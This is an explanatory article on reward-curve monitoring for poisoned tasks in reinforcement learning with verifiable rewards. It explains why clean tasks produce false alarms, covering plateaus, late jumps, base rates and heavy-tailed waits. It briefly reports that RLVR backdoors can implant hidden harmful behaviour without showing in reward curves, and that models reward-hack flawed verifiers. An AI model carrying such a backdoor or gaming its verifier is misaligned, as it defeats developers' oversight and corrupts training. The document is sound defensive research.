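# False alarms from clean tasks when reward curves are monitored for poisoning

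## What a reward-curve alarm is, and when it is false

Reward-curve monitoring is a way of looking for sabotage in the training of a language model. The developer records how often the model succeeds at each task during training, and a program searches these reward curves for shapes that a tampered task might produce. The program raises an alarm when it finds one, and the alarm is false if nobody tampered with the task. False alarms are a serious problem because clean tasks also produce odd shapes. For example, a model can fail at a clean task for most of a run and then master it within a few steps.

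The training at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the scorer had usually been a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, replaced the reward model with a verification function, a program that checks, for example, the answer to a mathematics problem or whether a reply followed an instruction.

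A task is one prompt and a verifier, the program that scores answers to it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at startups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a cloned spreadsheet application in which the model has to build a pivot table from raw data and the verifier compares the output with a reference solution. The clone can support hundreds of such tasks, which together make an environment. Some people in the trade use "environment" only for a single software container with a single task. For monitoring, the useful definition is a set of tasks that share tools, a verifier and usually a supplier, because anyone who can tamper with one task can probably tamper with the rest.

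### One task, eight attempts

One example task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 7 but not by 2. The verifier compares the last number in the model's answer with the correct answer, 71. The model makes eight attempts, or rollouts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Two have 71 as their last number and receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0. The estimated pass rate is 2/8, or 25%.

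A task's reward curve plots that estimate each time the task comes up in training. With eight rollouts, the estimate can take only nine values. Two successes in eight are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true pass rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%, so a good deal of the movement in any such curve is due to chance.

What the model learns from the eight rollouts depends on the algorithm. Much RLVR work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, with groups of 64 rollouts per question. GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, write this relative score, the advantage, as

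advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ)

where δ is a small positive constant. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each accepted rollout therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58, and the update makes the text of the two accepted rollouts more probable and the text of the other six less so. A rarer success gets a harder push. Had only one rollout in eight succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65.

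### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator in the formula is 0. Without δ the expression would be 0/0; *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard implementations and sets the advantage to zero in that case. Either way, the group doesn't push the model in any direction. The same happens when all eight succeed, because every reward then equals the mean of 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, these are the only two such cases.

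The rule has exceptions, because a weight update can depend on more than the reward. Many versions of GRPO include a KL term, which penalizes drift from a reference model (*DeepSeekMath* gave it a coefficient of 0.04), and *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) points out that this term remains when the advantages vanish. However, it does not favor any rollout over another. A length penalty is another exception. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the company Reflection describes training a large open-weight model with a GRPO-style method, mentions a length penalty that also applies to failed rollouts. Eight failures of unequal length then receive unequal rewards, and the model learns to make its failed rollouts shorter.

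A task's pass rate can change even when its group produces no update, because other tasks in the same batch still change the weights, and what the model learns from them can carry over. Reflection trained Beam on no search or browsing tasks during the first 83% of its run, yet its score on BrowseComp, a browsing benchmark, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks. A task that has taught the model nothing for weeks can start to yield successes entirely because of training on other tasks, and its own reward curve does not show the cause.

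Uniform groups are common. If the true pass rate is 2%, the chance that eight rollouts all fail is 0.98⁸, or 85%; with 64 rollouts it is still 27%. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. According to Chang and colleagues, many groups contain only failures early in training on hard problems. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, which trained agents to operate phone screens, found that groups with equal rewards persisted throughout training and that their share tended to grow, as the model became consistently right on some prompts and consistently wrong on others. Long flat stretches at the bottom or top of a reward curve are therefore a normal result of the algorithm.

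### Why developers watch single tasks

An average over all tasks would be smoother and easier to read, but it would hide almost any change confined to a small part of the pool. Reflection's report describes a starting pool of several million tasks, which the team filtered to nearly one million for the final run. If the pass rate in a 500-task environment rose from 0% to 100% overnight, the average pass rate over the filtered pool would rise by about 0.05 percentage points.

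The other reason is where the tasks come from. Reflection took them from open-source repositories, bought them from vendors and generated them with its own software. Barber and Denain describe a market where specialised startups compete with older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, and most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. According to *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, there are dozens of vendors, and Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought exactly the same products as American ones. A tampered environment sold in that market could therefore reach several developers' models at once. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the same worry in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, since each stage of training after the first, general one draws on different sources, any of which may be untrustworthy.

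A poisoned task is one whose prompt or verifier somebody has deliberately altered to teach the model something its developer does not want. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* that poisoned training data can implant hidden harmful behaviour through RLVR with almost no effect on the model's training performance. This result is a reason to monitor reward curves for poisoning, but it also shows a limit of doing so, since a poison may leave the curve unchanged.

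Monitoring is at least cheap, because developers have other uses for the same numbers. Reflection discarded tasks whose groups came back all or mostly zeros, or all or mostly full marks, as too hard or too easy for the model. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports a run with 147 environments and about 2.2 million available tasks, of which the model trained on 30,509; a curriculum that favoured learning progress set the sampling rates, and no curriculum can do that without some running measure of progress. The catch is how little data each curve contains. Reflection reports over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. Spread evenly over a million tasks that would be about a hundred rollouts each, which in groups of eight makes a dozen points on the plot. (The even spread and the group size are assumptions made for the arithmetic.)

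### Clean, broken and poisoned

A detector here is any procedure that compares a reward curve with a description of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. It may be a one-line formula or a trained model. Much of the trouble with false alarms arises because a detector assesses only the shape of the curve, whereas the definition of a poisoned task depends on someone's intention.

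Many tasks are faulty without being poisoned. The Beam report lists faults that make a task look harder than it is, including unreachable websites, overly strict memory or time limits, and errors in the prompt's format. An answer that leaks into the question makes the task look easier. ChinaTalk mentions that a vendor's early versions may have buggy application clones and grading rubrics that reward the wrong behaviour. A model may also find a flaw in a verifier and collect reward without doing the work. This is reward hacking, and it can happen without sabotage. Reflection removed tasks from its pool when it observed new hacks during training.

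All these tasks count as clean for a poison detector because nobody altered them on purpose to corrupt the model. An alarm on one of them is a false alarm, even if it helps an engineer find a bug. A developer could reasonably count such alarms as successes, and a tool sold as a general fault-finder should do so. But this choice changes the measured error rate without any change in the detector, so the rate is hard to interpret without a definition of "clean".

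Three proportions describe how well a detector works, and they have different denominators:

- The detection rate is the share of poisoned units on which it raises an alarm.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean units on which it raises an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right.

A false-positive rate can be counted per task, per environment or per check of a curve, and it means little unless the reader knows which. Verifiers also make mistakes, sometimes accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. It is best to reserve the terms "false accept" and "false reject" for these events within a task, to distinguish them from a detector's false positive, which is a verdict on the whole task.

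### Heavy tails

Whether a reward curve is unusual enough to justify an alarm depends on how much ordinary curves vary, and the normal distribution is a poor model of that variation. In a normal distribution, values become rare very quickly with distance from the mean. About 1 in 740 is more than three standard deviations above it, and about 1 in 3.5 million is more than five. Human height is roughly normally distributed, which is why nobody is three times as tall as the average.

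A heavy-tailed distribution has no such effective ceiling. Formally, a quantity X has a heavy tail if, as x grows, the probability P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than e^(−λx) for every positive λ. Extreme values are still rare, but they occur at sizes that would be almost impossible under a normal or exponential distribution.

Beam's training provides a measured example, though it concerns how long each rollout took rather than a reward curve. The median was about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% of rollouts ran for more than an hour. An exponential distribution with the same median comes close, putting 3% above an hour, but it badly underestimates how many take more than six hours. Under that distribution, about one rollout in a billion would take that long, so a run of somewhat over 100 million rollouts would probably contain none. In the actual run, about one training step in five included at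 least one.

The corresponding quantity for a reward curve is the waiting time, which is the amount of training a task receives before its first success or before its pass rate jumps. If the waiting times of clean tasks have a tail of this kind, a developer who sets an alarm threshold at three standard deviations may see more clean tasks cross it than the expected 1 in 740.

### Why a small error rate produces mostly false alarms

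Poisoned environments are presumably rare, so most alarms from even a good detector are false. If they were common, a modest excess of false alarms would do little harm. The following figures are invented for illustration; no published study appears to have measured the false-positive rate of a poison detector on clean RLVR curves.

A developer trains on 2,000 environments, 4 of them poisoned. The detector catches 80% of the poisoned ones, or 3.2 on average. If its false-positive rate is 1% per environment, it also raises about 20 false alarms on the 1,996 clean ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is then 3.2 out of about 23, or 14%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it raises about 100 false alarms for the same 3.2 correct ones, and precision falls to 3%.

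| False-positive rate per environment | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | about 3 | about 3 | 50% |
| 1% | about 20 | about 3 | 14% |
| 5% | about 100 | about 3 | 3% |

If a share π of units is poisoned, a detector with detection rate d and false-positive rate f has a precision of πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). When π is as small as 0.002, most alarms are false unless f is tiny. For half the alarms to be right, f would have to fall to 0.16%. Raising the detection rate hardly helps. A detector that caught all 4 poisoned environments, at a false-positive rate of 1%, would still have a precision of only 17%.

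An alarm with a precision of 14% is still useful. It raises the chance that a given environment is poisoned from 0.2% to about seventy times that, and a team can check the 23 flagged environments by hand. With a million clean tasks, the same 1% false-alarm rate would leave the team 10,000 false alarms to review.

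## What the curves of clean tasks look like

A detector's false alarm rate depends on how often clean tasks produce strange curves. Nobody seems to have counted this across a large training run. The evidence comes from experiments with other aims, mostly testing whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model anything new. The researchers generated their tasks or took them from public datasets, so it is reasonable to treat the tasks as clean. The models were small (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), and the tasks were mostly mathematics and programming. Most of the published curves average over many related tasks, and a single task's curve can look quite different.

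### Long plateaus and late jumps

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a particularly clear late jump in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They built DELTA, a benchmark of artificial programming tasks sorted into families. Some families use the rules of Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text syntax for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the puzzles could not have been in any model's earlier training data. In one family, each puzzle asks for a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The verifier runs the factory on a set of test cases and gives a reward of 1 only if the factory passes them all.

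Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Plain GRPO made no progress because every attempt failed. The researchers then trained the model for about 100 steps with partial credit, rewarding it for the share of test cases passed. Once it occasionally produced a complete solution, they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

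That curve is an average over the family, but the curve of a single puzzle can be roughly estimated. Each step used 48 of the 742 training puzzles, with 16 rollouts per puzzle. If the sampling was even, each puzzle came up about every 15 steps, or 29 times during the plateau. That makes about 465 rollouts per puzzle, with fewer than five successes on average. At the reported speed of about three days per 1,000 steps, the plateau lasted some 32 hours. A single puzzle's curve would therefore have shown more than a day of almost unbroken zeros followed by full marks.

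Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, on the same puzzles. They also saw it with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Manufactoria puzzles about repeating colour patterns. In that run, the pass rate later collapsed when training continued after the curve had levelled off. The curve of a single clean task can therefore contain a long plateau, a steep rise and a steep fall.

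In another replication, which used ordinary programming, the model had to write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside a polygon and gives their position at a chosen time. The training set held 6,000 such tasks from six families. The model could already solve a few of them, so the researchers skipped the warm-up. The full-pass rate stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to about 70% around step 200. At 48 tasks per step, the run had processed 9,600 prompts by that point, so the average task had come up fewer than two times. The improvement on any one task must therefore have come almost entirely from training on the others. A single task's curve would have had only one or two points before the jump, too few to show a plateau.

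The timing of a jump also depends on the training method. When the researchers saved successful rollouts and added them to later groups for the same puzzle, the jump came earlier. Showing the model its failed test cases also made the jump come earlier, but made training less stable. On the repeating-pattern puzzles, which the model could occasionally solve from the start, a run without a warm-up improved slowly, with some setbacks, while a run with a warm-up improved faster and more steadily. Both runs used the same tasks and verifier.

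These experiments show that the reward on a clean task can jump late in training to nearly its maximum. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Sun and colleagues looked for tasks that the model initially failed.

### First successes, and how many are luck

A rise in success rate from 1% to 100% is hard to explain by chance, but a single first success is much more likely to be luck, so a detector that reacts to first successes needs to allow for lucky ones.

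Zhu, Liu and colleagues followed individual tasks rather than averages in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 problems for ten steps, with eight rollouts per problem at each step. First successes were most frequent at the first step. They restarted training from that checkpoint with the same settings and data order, so that only the random sampling of rollouts differed. They then tested each problem with 64 rollouts and counted it as solved if at least one was correct.

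In one of these replays, an average of 120 training problems over three runs went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In another, the averages were about 118 and 103. The researchers computed the waiting time to a first success over a window of only the first three steps. The 120 problems are about 12% of all 1,024, but the researchers do not report how many were unsolved at the start, so we cannot calculate what share of the unsolved problems became solved.

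Much of this traffic could be sampling noise. Suppose that the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and that training does not change it. The chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts is then

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 47%.

The problem will look unsolved in one test and solved in the next with probability 0.53 × 0.47, or 25%, and the reverse is equally likely. About 470 such problems would produce about 117 moves in each direction without any learning. It is unknown whether the set contained that many, but noise would produce this near balance between gains and losses. On Math-Beyond, a separate set of hard problems, gains and losses were less balanced. In the first replay, an average of 12 of the 134 unsolved problems became solved, and about 5 solved problems became unsolved. This is better evidence of learning, though the numbers are small.

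The researchers also started five runs from a shared checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. For these runs they do report the number of unsolved problems, 696, of which an average of 14.9% became solved. First successes within a short window are evidently common, whether they come from luck, learning or both.

### A signal in the failures

Zhu and colleagues also asked whether a model's failed attempts contain any sign that a success is near. They looked at entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about its next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

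H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The exponential of H is roughly the number of continuations between which the model is choosing. It is 1 when the model is certain and 4 when four tokens are equally likely. The researchers computed it from the 20 likeliest tokens at each position and then took a ratio:

early ratio = mean of exp(H) over the first 20% of the response / mean of exp(H) over the whole response.

A ratio above 1 means that the model was more uncertain at the start of a response than on average. Failed responses to problems the model was about to solve tended to have higher ratios than failed responses to problems that stayed unsolved. A plausible explanation is that a model that still starts its responses in several ways is more likely to find one that works.

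The signal is weak for judging a single task. The researchers tested a similar ratio on 512 programming problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The ratio averaged 1.0985 in the 83 cases where a problem became solved at the next step and 1.0709 in the 550 where it did not. In a random pair with one case from each group, the problem about to be solved has the higher ratio about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even 61% may be too high, because the researchers tried three definitions of "early" on these data and kept the one that separated the cases best, which was the first half of the response.

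The comparison between replays is weaker still. The replay with the higher early ratios had 120 first successes and the other about 118, and counts of this size can easily differ by ten or more by chance. First successes can also be lucky. If many "newly solved" problems had a small but constant pass rate all along, the ratio may partly identify problems that are within reach rather than ones whose pass rate is about to jump.

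Recording the ratio takes little computation, since the training program has already computed the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues used the ratio in a training method that penalizes failures by different amounts when every attempt in a group fails, and the extra calculation took about 0.03% of the time per step.

### Solved problems that drop out again

Chen, Zheng and colleagues handled the problem of luck more carefully in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes) over about 7,500 competition problems. Before and during training, they gave the model 256 attempts at each of 976 other problems, and again counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was correct. The untrained model solved 711 of them and failed at 265.

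After two epochs, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems that were originally unsolved. By the end of training it solved only 38 of them, and 152 of the 711 originally solved problems had become unsolved. Noise alone would have produced about equal numbers of gains and losses. There were four times as many losses as gains, so the model had really gotten worse at some problems.

A simple test indicates which changes in individual problems are credible. If a problem's pass rate stayed the same across two batches of 256 attempts, each correct answer would be about equally likely to fall in either batch. The chance that all c correct answers fell in the later batch would therefore be roughly 1 in 2ᶜ, which is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 70 early gains, 43 rested on a single correct answer and only 3 on five or more. The evidence for losses was stronger, as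 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more correct answers before training.

The researchers attribute the losses to how RLVR distributes rewards. The model samples its most probable solutions most often, so they receive most of the reinforcement and become even more probable. Rarer approaches become less probable as a result, and the model can no longer solve problems that require them.

Few of these losses would be visible in a reward curve. A problem solved in 5 of 256 attempts has an estimated pass rate of 2%, so most of its groups of eight rollouts would contain only failures anyway. If the model stopped solving it, the curve would lose only some scattered blips near the bottom of the plot. The experiment also covered only one training run and tested problems outside the training set. The model may well lose tasks less often when it keeps receiving rewards on them.

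### Tasks that never improve

On some clean tasks, the reward stays low until the end of training. On some of these, the model occasionally answers correctly and receives the reward but still doesn't improve.

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, counted such tasks among mathematics problems, using three small models. They called a problem hard if the model's initial success rate was below 10%. A hard problem was "unlearnable" if the model produced at least one correct rollout during training but still had a success rate below 10% when validation performance had levelled off. They ran every training setup three times and classified a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed.

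| Model | No correct rollout in at least one run | Correct rollouts, never learned | Learned | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5% | 30.2% | 25.6% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 21.9% | 31.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2% | 16.7% | 14.2% | 21.9% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems. In two of the three setups, more of these problems were unlearnable than learned. A detector that treats no improvement as suspicious would therefore flag a large share of the hard problems in an ordinary mathematics dataset.

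The last column is 100% minus the sum of the others. It presumably consists of problems that the model learned in some runs but not in others, although the model, data and algorithm were the same. For the two Qwen models, that is about a fifth of the hard problems. A large difference between a task's curve and its curve in an earlier run can therefore arise from chance alone.

Chen, He and Zhao tried several ways to make the unlearnable problems improve. In one experiment they gave every group exactly one correct rollout and seven incorrect ones, reusing old successes when necessary. The learnable problems then improved more slowly, and the unlearnable ones still did not improve. Relaxing the limits on update size did not help, and neither did training on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64 rollouts.

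Their own explanation is that the model represents these problems poorly, so what it learns elsewhere does not carry over to them. The updates that correct answers to these problems would produce had little in common with those from other problems. The correct answers also often rested on bad reasoning. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a region in which all coordinates are zero or positive. It drew a square with negative coordinates, multiplied the area by an unjustified factor of 1/8 and got 32, which happened to be correct. Rewarding answers like this teaches the model little that it can reuse.

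According to a footnote in the same paper, the rewards on some unlearnable problems did rise sharply when training continued for longer, and performance on the validation problems fell at the same time. The footnote gives no count and no cause, though memorization of the training answers would be one explanation. Someone looking for sabotage would take seriously a late jump in one task's reward together with worse performance elsewhere, but here the pattern occurred in public mathematics problems.

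Partial credit does not always lead to full solutions either. When Sun and colleagues tried their warm-up on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of test cases passed rose a little and then levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero.

### Steps caused by gaps in difficulty

The shape of a task's curve depends partly on which other tasks are in the training pool. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* by changing the gaps between difficulty levels.

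In the simplest experiment, a very small neural network had to track a position on a 96-position dial through a series of turns. It received a reward only if the final position was correct, and a longer series made the task harder. The network soon learned the task when trained only on series of 5 turns, but its reward stayed nearly flat when it was trained only on series of 15 or 45. When trained on a mixture of 5, 15 and 45, it improved on each length in turn, from shortest to longest, with short plateaus in between. With a mixture of only 5 and 35, the reward on the longer series stayed near zero for the entire run.

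Huang and colleagues then trained language models to multiply pairs of numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on numbers with 3 to 9 digits, using either every length or only 3, 6 and 9, and Qwen3-4B-Base on numbers with either 4, 6 and 10 digits or 4, 10 and 18. Each sample's length was random, with no schedule from easy to hard. When the gaps between lengths were small, the models still progressed steadily from shorter to longer numbers. When the gaps were large, the harder lengths stayed near zero for long periods, and then either jumped late or never improved. The researchers also give a mathematical theory of why the delays grow so long.

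The reward curve for six-digit multiplication can therefore be fairly smooth in one run and step-shaped in another, even when the six-digit tasks and their verifier are unchanged. A developer who filters out a band of medium-difficulty tasks, or stops buying from the vendor that supplied them, could lengthen the plateaus in the curves of the remaining harder tasks.

How well a model learns a task depends on its earlier training as well as on the task's difficulty. Sun and colleagues trained a model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then trained one version of it on the repeating-pattern puzzles and another on puzzles of similar difficulty that required reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. They then trained both versions on the same puzzles about finding a colour sequence. The version that had practised patterns mastered nearly all of these puzzles, while the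 version that had practised binary numbers stayed at a low pass rate.

### Changes in the measurement

A curve can also jump because the developer has changed how it scores or records rollouts, even if the model has not changed.

The reward switch in the DELTA experiment is an example. A program that passed half the test cases earned 0.5 during the warm-up and 0 after the switch. A plot of the raw reward would therefore fall steeply for all 742 puzzles at the same point in training, just as the model was approaching its breakthrough. Switching in the other direction would produce a sudden rise.

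The program that extracts the final answer can have a similar effect. Mathematics models normally put their answer in a box, and a strict verifier may look for the box in only one place. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead accepted a response if any boxed expression in it was correct. This raised the untrained model's scores on every benchmark and also helped the trained models, especially on one set of university-level problems, although the mathematics had not changed. If a developer made the same correction mid-run, scores would suddenly rise on every task with correct but misplaced answers.

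Length limits work in the same way. Chen, Zheng and colleagues allowed responses of up to 3,072 tokens in training but 4,096 in evaluation, to avoid cutting off the model's reasoning. A solution that reaches the correct answer at token 3,500 fails under the training limit but succeeds under the evaluation limit. The reward on a task with many such solutions could stay at zero for weeks, then jump when the developer raised the limit. Faulty infrastructure, such as an unreachable website (one of the faults on Reflection's list), could also keep the reward at zero until somebody repaired it.

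The curve also depends on when the software records the reward. In one experiment, Chen, He and Zhao put exactly one correct rollout in every group of eight. A curve drawn from those groups would be flat at 12.5% however good the model was, so they plotted the average over all the rollouts they had originally sampled. Similarly, if the training software discards groups whose rollouts all got the same reward and only then records the pass rate, the curve can never show 0% or 100%.

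Most of these changes affect many tasks at once and leave a trace in the configuration or the code. That makes them easier to rule out than a real change in the model, if someone has kept the records.

### Why the average curve can still be smooth

The overall training curve can be smooth despite all this. In the run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, for example, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% after epoch 5 to 77.1% at the end, about half a percentage point per epoch. Over the same period, the average rate of correct answers on two of the benchmarks outside the training set hardly changed, going from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

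Averaging hides jumps when they happen at different times. Imagine 10,000 tasks, each of which goes from 0% to 100% in a single step, with the jumps spread evenly over 1,000 steps. About ten tasks jump at each step, so the average pass rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, in almost a straight line. More generally, if every task jumps from 0% to 100%, the average pass rate at step t is the share of tasks that have jumped by then:

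average pass rate at t = F(t),

where F is the cumulative distribution of the jump times. The average is smooth as long as the jump times are well spread out, however abrupt each jump is.

A pool in which all 10,000 tasks improved gradually, by 0.1 percentage points per step, would have the same average. But halfway through, every group of eight rollouts in the jumping pool would have either no successes or eight. In the gradual pool, 71% of groups would have three, four or five successes, and fewer than 1% would have none or eight.

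Real runs seem to fall between these extremes. In the run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the share of groups with seven or eight successes rose from 16% to 64% by the end. If every problem had the average pass rate of 77%, the share would have been about 42%. If the model had always solved some problems and always failed the rest, it would have been 77%. The model had therefore learned some problems much better than others. That fits a pool with many step-shaped curves, but it would also fit gradual learning that began at different times.

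The reward curve for Chen, He and Zhao's learnable problems rises smoothly, but it appears to be an average for the whole category, so here too the individual problems may not have improved smoothly. For a similar reason, Sun and colleagues recommend that evaluations track the hardest tasks separately.

The average reward across tasks does jump when many of them improve together. The 742 colour-sequence puzzles improved together, apparently because one strategy solves them all, and so did the 6,000 bouncing-ball tasks. This limits what a developer can infer from an environment's overall curve. If the tasks in a clean environment all depend on one skill that the model lacks, their average reward may stay near zero for a long time and then jump. A tampered verifier shared by all the tasks could produce the same curve.

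## Why waiting times have heavy tails

Clean tasks in the same pool can need very different amounts of training before their pass rates jump. Much of this spread can come from differences in starting pass rate. If the model almost never solves a task, the training algorithm has few successes to reinforce, so the pass rate rises slowly. A large pool probably contains some tasks with extremely low starting pass rates. Training on related tasks can shorten the waiting times and make many jumps happen together.

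### One task on its own

The simplest model of a task has one adjustable number, z, which sets the pass rate p through the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here z is the logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p). A pass rate of 50% corresponds to z = 0, and a pass rate of 0.1% to about −6.9. Gradient ascent moves z in proportion to the slope of p with respect to z, which is p(1 − p). The resulting change in p is that slope times the change in z, so the slope enters twice:

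dz/dt = c p(1 − p)

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × dz/dt = c p²(1 − p)²,

where c stands for the learning rate. When p is small, successes are rare, and each one also moves p very little. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same factor [p(1 − p)]² by sorting a language model's answers into good and bad ones.

Near zero the equation is almost dp/dt = cp², and its solution is 1/p = 1/p₀ − ct, where p₀ is the starting pass rate. The wait is therefore about 1/(cp₀). The full equation can also be solved exactly. The time from one pass rate to another is the difference in F(p), divided by c, where

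F(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p)).

With c = 1, a task takes about 1,000 time units to reach 10% from a start of 0.1%, and about 10,000 from 0.01%. Going from 10% to 90% then takes only about 27. A task that starts at 0.1% therefore spends 97% of its climb to 90% below 10%, and half of the wait to reach 10% passes before it reaches 0.2%. Eight rollouts per visit are too few to reveal that early progress, so the curve would look like a plateau followed by a jump, although the equation contains no sudden change.

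If p₀ = 0, the pass rate never changes, but a developer can't distinguish a pass rate of zero from a very small one. A task with no successes in 1,000 attempts could still have a pass rate of up to about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

### Small and large groups

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this changes the speed of learning. Suppose that a share m of the rollouts in a group succeed. In the one-parameter model, the successes and failures together raise z by

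η × m(1 − m) / √(m(1 − m)) = η √(m(1 − m)),

where η is the learning rate. (This ignores the small constant δ.) A group with no successes contributes nothing, as before. One success in eight raises z by 0.33η, and four in eight raise it by 0.5η.

The effect on the wait depends on the group size G. If Gp is well above one, m is close to p, and the pass rate grows as

dp/dt = η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2).

Rad and colleagues give the same equation for GRPO with a perfect verifier. The wait is then about 2/(η√p₀), so a starting pass rate 100 times lower makes the wait only ten times longer.

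If Gp is well below one, nearly every group is empty. About a share Gp of the groups contain a single success, and each of those raises z by η√(G − 1)/G. The average rise is therefore ηp√(G − 1), and the pass rate grows as

dp/dt ≈ η √(G − 1) p².

The wait is again proportional to 1/p₀, but shorter by a constant factor of √(G − 1). One law changes to the other near p = 1/G, which is 12.5% for groups of eight and 1.6% for groups of 64. The tasks with the longest waits therefore follow the 1/p₀ law at any practical group size.

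Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the plainest form of REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, maximizes the average pass rate. They show that GRPO maximizes something close to the average of arcsin(√p), where p is the pass rate. This function rises very steeply near p = 0, so GRPO puts more weight on rare successes. But the extra weight has no effect when a group of samples contains no successes.

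The table gives waits calculated from these equations with c and η set to 1. One unit is then one visit to the task.

| Stretch of the curve | Plain gradient | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 95 | 37 | 14 |
| From 0.1% to 10% | 1,000 | 380 | 58 |
| From 0.01% to 10% | 10,000 | 3,800 | 195 |
| From 10% to 90% | 27 | 13 | 11 |

These figures describe average progress, and luck makes waiting times vary more. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a group of eight contains a success about once in 125 visits, and about one such task in eleven would still have no success after 300 visits. Rad and colleagues compare this noise to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population, and estimate that its typical size shrinks as 1/√G. Their estimate treats the noise as many small random steps, a poor approximation when 99 groups in 100 provide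 no learning signal.

The 1/p₀ law also holds for large learning steps. If the learning rate were so high that one success nearly solved the task, the wait would be the time to the first success, which averages about 1/(Gp₀) visits.

### What a single parameter leaves out

A language model can be right or wrong in many ways, so Rad and colleagues group answers into approaches, each with its own parameter. The growth rate is then also multiplied by the chance that two correct rollouts use the same approach plus the chance that two incorrect ones do. With one correct approach and 100 equally common wrong ones, this factor is 1.01. With ten equally common correct approaches and the same wrong ones, it is 0.11, and the wait is about nine times as long. The wait still depends on 1/p₀, but two tasks with equal starting pass rates can have quite different waits.

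The wait can be much longer still if the reward has more than two values. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, study policies with a separate parameter for each action. In plain policy gradient, each parameter grows in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage over the average reward. In one example, three actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially chooses them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. The second-best action's parameter initially grows more than four times as fast as the best one's, because the policy chooses that action more often. The policy drifts towards the second-best action and needs over 7,000 iterations to escape.

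In other cases, the escape time can grow exponentially. This trap could arise with partial credit, for example if a program that passes nearly all the test cases gets nearly the full reward, but not with rewards of 0 and 1, because all wrong answers then get the same reward.

Mei and Osband also propose a modified gradient that largely ignores actions with below-average rewards. They prove that its escape time is at most

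(4K / Δε₀) × ln(π_j / π₁),

where K is the number of actions, Δ is the reward gap between the best action and the policy's current favourite, ε₀ is the starting probability of not choosing the favourite, and the logarithm compares the starting probabilities of the favourite (π_j) and the best action (π₁). They describe this bound as logarithmic, but it still contains 1/ε₀. Their theorem requires the best action to have at least a 1/K share of ε₀. If p₀ is the best action's starting probability, ε₀ is then at most Kp₀, and the bound is at least 4/(Δp₀) times the logarithm. The guaranteed escape time therefore still grows slightly faster than 1/p₀.

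Verifier errors also affect the wait. Rad and colleagues define

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate.

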